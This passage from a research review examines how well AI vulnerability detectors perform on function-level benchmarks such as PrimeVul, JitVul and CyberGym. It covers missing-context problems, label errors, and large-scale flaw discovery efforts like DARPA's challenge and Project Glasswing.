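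Scores are much lower for systems that do not see the repair. *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which traces suspicious data through the whole project. The table compares it with VulTrial, in which several language-model agents argue over the code as if in court, and ReVD, a small model trained on PrimeVul. *VulTriage* (2026) describes another system, which adds information about weakness types and how data moves through the function.

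| System | Model | Pair-correct | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulTrial | GPT-4o | 18.6% | 11.5% | 7.1 |
| ReVD | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 17.9% | 2.3% | 15.6 |
| AEGIS | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.0% | 14.5% | 13.6 |
| VulTriage, as published | GPT-4o | 33.8% | 6.7% | 27.1 |
| VulTriage, re-run by Lbath and Amini | GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.0% | 7.6% | 18.4 |
| REVA | GLM-5.3-Flash | 22.3% | 2.3% | 20.0 |

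VulTriage has the highest published score in the table, but Lbath and Amini could not reproduce it. Kaniewski and colleagues got no more than 21% when they ran VulTriage with open models, most of which did not answer in the format it required.

AEGIS got far more pairs right than ReVD but also reversed far more, so its net score is slightly lower. Fang and colleagues argue that ReVD's net score is inflated because ReVD flags so many functions, but a high flag rate alone can't raise the score, since random guessing has a net score of zero on average at any flag rate. The high flag rate is still a practical drawback, as ReVD flagged 58% of the fixed functions, compared with 37% for AEGIS.

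None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026, which are much better at coding than GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8 and may also do better on pairs.

### Could wrong labels or missing context explain the low scores?

Wrong "vulnerable" labels can account for only a small part of the failures on PrimeVul. If 8% to 14% of the functions labeled vulnerable are harmless, a perfect detector would classify both versions in those pairs as safe and still get 86% to 92% of all pairs right. Wrong labels are a bigger problem in VulnPatchPairs. If only 36% of its "vulnerable" functions are vulnerable, a perfect detector would get 36% of the pairs right. The seven models tested by Cichoń and Dmitruk scored well below that, between 8% and 15%.

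Some of the fixed versions may also be mislabeled, because a repair can remove one flaw and leave others. For example, PrimeVul lists identical code for the function `gen_assignment`, from the programming language mruby, as the fixed version for one CVE and the vulnerable version for another. Any detector that labels identical code the same way must get one of them wrong. Wang and Huang conclude that security depends on which requirement the code has to meet, but a simpler explanation is that the first repair left a second flaw.

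Wang and Huang also reviewed Phoenix's 97 false alarms and found that 17 pointed to real concerns in the repaired code. In the media software GPAC, for example, a repair enlarged a buffer but introduced a new overflow. If other models' false alarms were similar, most would still be mistakes.

Ding and colleagues point out that a function's safety may depend on code elsewhere in the project, such as a caller that has already checked the input. Without the calling code, a careful model could flag both versions, because the repair fixes one operation while others still look unsafe. Some pairs may therefore be impossible to judge from the function alone. Results from human experts would help show how many, but Cichoń and Dmitruk had none for these pairs.

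Adding context has not yet made a clear difference for the probe. Lbath and Amini gave it information about the surrounding project, including where other code calls the function. Removing this information lowered validation accuracy by one percentage point, which could be due to chance. They expect context to matter more for flaws that involve several functions.

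## Whether one function is enough to judge

Devign, ReVeal and PrimeVul all test whether a model can detect a vulnerability by looking at a single function. Risse and colleagues argue that this is usually impossible because the answer depends on code outside the function. Some newer benchmarks supply that code, and others run the program to see whether it crashes. AI systems that work on whole programs have found thousands of real flaws, although language models still score poorly on single functions.

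### The missing-context study

Risse and colleagues collected all 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection that 12 leading conferences and journals published from 2020 to 2024. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether a single function is vulnerable, and the share reached 95% in 2024. Big-Vul, Devign or ReVeal was used in 53 of the papers.

The researchers then returned to the 151 functions, out of 300 in their label audit, that really were vulnerable. Two security researchers separately judged whether a reader could identify each flaw from the function alone. They agreed in 98% of cases and, after discussing the rest, concluded that none of the 151 flaws could be identified this way.

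| What the reader would also need to know | Functions |
|---|---|
| What another function does or returns | 73 (48%) |
| Which values callers can pass in | 64 (42%) |
| Global variables or build settings | 9 (6%) |
| How the program defines a data type | 3 (2%) |
| The state of the user's system | 2 (1%) |

A function in the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite divides by a number its caller supplies and crashes if that number is zero (CVE-2021-29599). A reader can't tell from the function alone whether any caller can pass a zero.

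Risse and colleagues also took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to think of a reasonable program in which each would cause a vulnerability. They succeeded for 82 of them.

These results depend on a strict standard. When a missing check could have gone in either the function or its caller, the researchers counted only the called function as vulnerable, which raised the share of caller-dependent flaws in the sample. For many C functions, it is also easy to invent a caller that uses them unsafely. The 82 cases show that a "secure" label describes a function within a particular program, but they don't rule out useful clues in the function's text.

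Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a lower figure in *Graph Is the Verifier*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the code of 138 vulnerable functions and a summary of each flaw, and it classified 99 (71.7%) as requiring outside evidence. This estimate relies on one model's judgement.

### The same function with two callers

This invented function copies a label from a file and marks the end of the text:

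```c
void copy_label(char *out, const char *data, size_t length) {
    memcpy(out, data, length);
    out[length] = '\0';
}
```

Two programs use it. Both set aside 32 bytes for the label and read `length` from a file that a stranger may have written.

```c
/* Program A */
char label[32];
if (length < sizeof label)
    copy_label(label, data, length);

/* Program B */
char label[32];
copy_label(label, data, length);
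```

Program A copies at most 31 bytes, which leaves room for the end marker. Program B copies whatever length the file specifies and can overwrite the memory next to the label. `copy_label` is therefore safe in A and unsafe in B, but a function-level detector receives the same text for both and has to give the same answer. If B's programmer adds A's length check to the caller, `copy_label` becomes safe even though its own code hasn't changed.

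### A detector that only counts words

If the functions contain too little information, detectors must be getting their high scores some other way. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appears in a function, so it could not use word order or code structure. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

| Dataset and score | Word counts | Best published detector |
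|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul, F1 | 86% | 96% |
| Devign, F1 | 62% | 68% |
| Devign, accuracy | 63% | 68% |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 11% | 48% |

The Big-Vul result is the most striking, because flagging every function there would give an F1 of only about 9%. On Devign, flagging every function gives an F1 of more than 60%, so accuracy is better evidence that word counts help. Word counts hardly help on DiverseVul, where flagging every function would give an F1 of about 10%. Risse and colleagues acknowledge they did not prove that the published detectors rely on similar shortcuts. Their result shows only that a detector could score well on Big-Vul without understanding the code.

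### Ranking functions instead of judging them

A detector could still be useful without giving a definite verdict. A security reviewer with limited time has good reason to read `copy_label` before a function that adds two numbers, even without knowing what calls it. A detector that ranks functions by how suspicious they look only needs to be right on average. The missing context limits how good the ranking can be, but doesn't make it worthless.

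A benchmark for this use would need all the functions in a project, including the many harmless ones, and would count the confirmed flaws a reviewer finds in the first 50 or 100 functions on the list. Someone would have to check highly ranked functions with no known flaw, since some may contain undiscovered flaws. The ranking should also beat a simple one based on word counts or function length. PrimeVul's VD-S score, which limits false alarms to 0.5% of benign functions, comes closer to this test, but its benign functions come only from commits that fixed a flaw.

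Böhme later helped develop a way to measure the reviewer's effort. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) describes CREED, which has a language model list the assumptions behind a function and the conditions under which each would fail. It produces a list of possible flaws with explanations instead of a yes or no. Liu and Böhme tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 functions from recent CVEs.

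CREED correctly explained 39 of the 50 known flaws, but a reviewer would have to read an average of 7.9 findings for each flaw it explained. Reading only the first two findings per function would uncover 34 of the flaws, at 2.9 findings per flaw. Liu and Böhme also checked the first finding for every function by hand. Of these, 37 were real flaws, including 14 that were not the ones they were looking for. Ten of the 13 false alarms came from missing context, because the caller or a called function already prevented the problem.

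In 33 of 50 pairs of old and fixed functions, CREED reported the known flaw in the old version but not in the fixed one. This is far above the usual paired-test scores, but the scoring is more lenient because a model can report a different problem in the fixed version without losing credit. The test also cannot serve as a ranking benchmark. Every pair involved a known flaw, so the results do not show how many findings a reviewer would face across thousands of harmless functions.

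Function-level detectors continue to appear. *Mitigating fix reversal* (November 2026), which is about one such detector, cites the missing-context study and concludes that evaluations must also check how detectors respond to security-related changes in the code.

### JitVul: supplying the calling code

JitVul still requires a yes-or-no answer but gives the model access to the rest of the project. Yildiz, Teo and colleagues built it from 879 CVEs in PrimeVul, as they describe in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (2025). Each CVE comes with the project as it stood at the time and supplies two samples, a vulnerable function and its fixed version, for a total of 1,758. The name refers to "just-in-time" detection, which means checking a function when a commit changes it rather than scanning the entire project.

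Yildiz and colleagues compared three set-ups. In the first, the model saw only the function. In the second, it also received up to five related callers and called functions. In the third, it worked as an agent that could look up such code as needed. The table shows the share of pairs in which GPT-4o judged both versions correctly.

| What GPT-4o could see | Basic prompt | Told to reason step by step |
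|---|---|---|
| The function only | 1.0% | 15.0% |
| Up to five related functions as well | 1.0% | 18.7% |
| Any function it looked up | 17.6% | 19.1% |

With the basic prompt, the agent did far better than the other two set-ups, but most of its lead disappeared when the model reasoned step by step. The best result in the main comparison was 20.2%, for an agent using the smaller GPT-4o-mini. F1 was again misleading. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's F1 was 66% when it saw only the function and 58% as an agent.

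*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that adding the raw text of callers and called functions often made trained detectors worse, so a detector also needs to select the relevant code. Li and colleagues trained a small model to do this by querying a map of the project's code. It got 37.8% of PrimeVul pairs right, compared with 27.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers split the data by project, so these figures are not directly comparable with other PrimeVul scores.

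The newest JitVul scores are from September 2026, when Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models on 200 pairs. The models got between 9% and 23% of the pairs right, but the test included only the functions, not the surrounding code.

JitVul probably underrepresents the flaws for which context matters most. Yildiz and colleagues selected only CVEs whose repair changed a single function, which excludes those that required changes to several functions. They also don't know what share of the flaws in JitVul involves more than one function, because labelling this by hand took too much work.

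### ARVO and CyberGym: a crash instead of a label

A benchmark can also confirm flaws by running the program, as VulValidate did to check labels.

This requires running old software, which is hard because the tools and libraries it depends on change or disappear. For *ARVO*, Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt old versions of open-source C and C++ programs using records from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tries to crash programs by feeding them many random inputs. ARVO contains 6,138 flaws from 311 projects, each with a crashing input and working copies of the program from before and after the repair. Mei and colleagues reproduced 81% of the flaws they attempted, compared with about 37% for an earlier method.

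Mei and colleagues found errors in 1,518 of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records (14.5%), and more than 300 flaws listed as fixed were still unpatched. ARVO's method for locating the fix is 89.4% accurate.

ARVO is a dataset without tasks or scores. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) turned 1,368 of its flaws and 139 newer ones into a benchmark of 1,507 tasks from 188 projects. The agent gets the unrepaired code, typically about 390,000 lines, and a short description of the flaw. It has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, and it can run the program and retry after a failed attempt.

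The scoring software runs the input on both versions with sanitizers, which are checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. The agent passes if the old version crashes and the repaired one does not. The second condition excludes inputs that trigger a different flaw. The score is the share of tasks passed.

In the first tests, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 17.9% of the tasks without extended reasoning. On a random sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 passed 22.0% with high reasoning effort and 7.7% with minimal effort. Three models trained specifically for SWE-bench passed 2% or less, so skill at repairing ordinary bugs did not carry over to these tasks.

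Scores have since risen sharply. Tech Jack Solutions, a website that tracks CyberGym results, lists these figures from Anthropic:

| Model | CyberGym score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |

The Mythos Preview figure dates from April 2026 and covers all 1,507 tasks, with one attempt each. It is not strictly comparable with GPT-5's 22.0% on 300 tasks, but the difference in samples could hardly explain the 61-point gap.

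### What a crash test misses

Many flaws never cause a crash. CyberGym covers only errors that sanitizers can detect, mainly memory errors in C and C++. Wang and colleagues justify this by citing reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla that such errors make up more than 70% of serious vulnerabilities. The share is much lower across software in general. In Liu and Böhme's sample of recent CVEs, which covers ten programming languages, 40 of the 50 flaws had nothing to do with memory. One of these let users of a website system cancel other people's payments. A sanitizer would not detect it because the program runs normally throughout.

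CyberGym's main score also doesn't measure false alarms. The agent is given a description that indicates a flaw exists and roughly where it is, and failed attempts take time but carry no penalty. No task contains a sound program that the agent should leave alone. Finding a flaw without the description is much harder, and GPT-4.1's pass rate fell from about 9% to 3.5% when it was removed.

Wang and colleagues tested this harder skill by letting agents search the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, from which manual checks identified 22 distinct, previously unknown flaws. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes and found seven such flaws. Many crashes were duplicates or didn't count as new vulnerabilities, so a person still has to interpret them.

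Contamination is also possible, because the flaws and their repairs are public and may be in the models' training data. Wang and colleagues compared scores on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff and found no significant difference for any of four models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on the earlier flaws and 12.5% on the later ones. But the later groups had only 88 to 142 tasks, and GPT-4.1's score fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The comparison is probably no longer possible for the newest models, because the most recent flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025.

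A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), covers more of the work by requiring the agent to find the flaw, demonstrate it and write a patch. It uses 920 flaws from 139 projects.

### Real discoveries

In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' automated systems searched 54 million lines of real software for flaws planted by the organisers. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Because these totals are combined, any single system may have found far fewer. The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, one of which the software's maintainers discovered and repaired independently. DARPA's announcement gives no false-alarm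 rate.

Planted flaws let organisers count what the systems missed, but they may be easier to find than natural ones. FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found several previously unknown vulnerabilities but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved.

The largest published counts come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, as of May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, a false-alarm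 rate of 9.4%, and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

Maintainers were slower to confirm the flaws, and had patched 75 of the 530 serious ones that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributed this to the short time since the reports, unannounced patches and overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. Mozilla provides stronger confirmation because it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its own browser, Firefox 150, while testing the model.

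Anthropic's dashboard later listed 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected flaws before anyone has checked them. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be real. Another 3,225 findings went directly to maintainers without this independent check and may include false alarms. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure than the firms' verdicts, because a firm can be wrong and a maintainer may decide not to fix a confirmed bug.

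Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared these claims with Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%. Of five findings reported for curl, a widely used data-transfer program, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but still considers AI tools very valuable for finding flaws. These figures do not give an overall error rate either, because a withdrawn finding is not necessarily a false alarm and most of the ledger's entries were still awaiting a fix.

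These discoveries are compatible with low scores on single functions. An AI system searching a real project can read the callers, run the program and discard suspicions it cannot confirm, whereas in a function-level test it must classify every function immediately. The totals also come from very large searches, and nobody knows how many flaws the systems missed. A model could find thousands of flaws across 1,000 projects while missing most of the flaws in them.

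The studies of paired tests also used different models, none of them Mythos Preview. It is also unclear how much of the increase in discoveries comes from better models. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki (2026), Epoch AI concluded in June that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was uncertain because spending on the search had also risen sharply.
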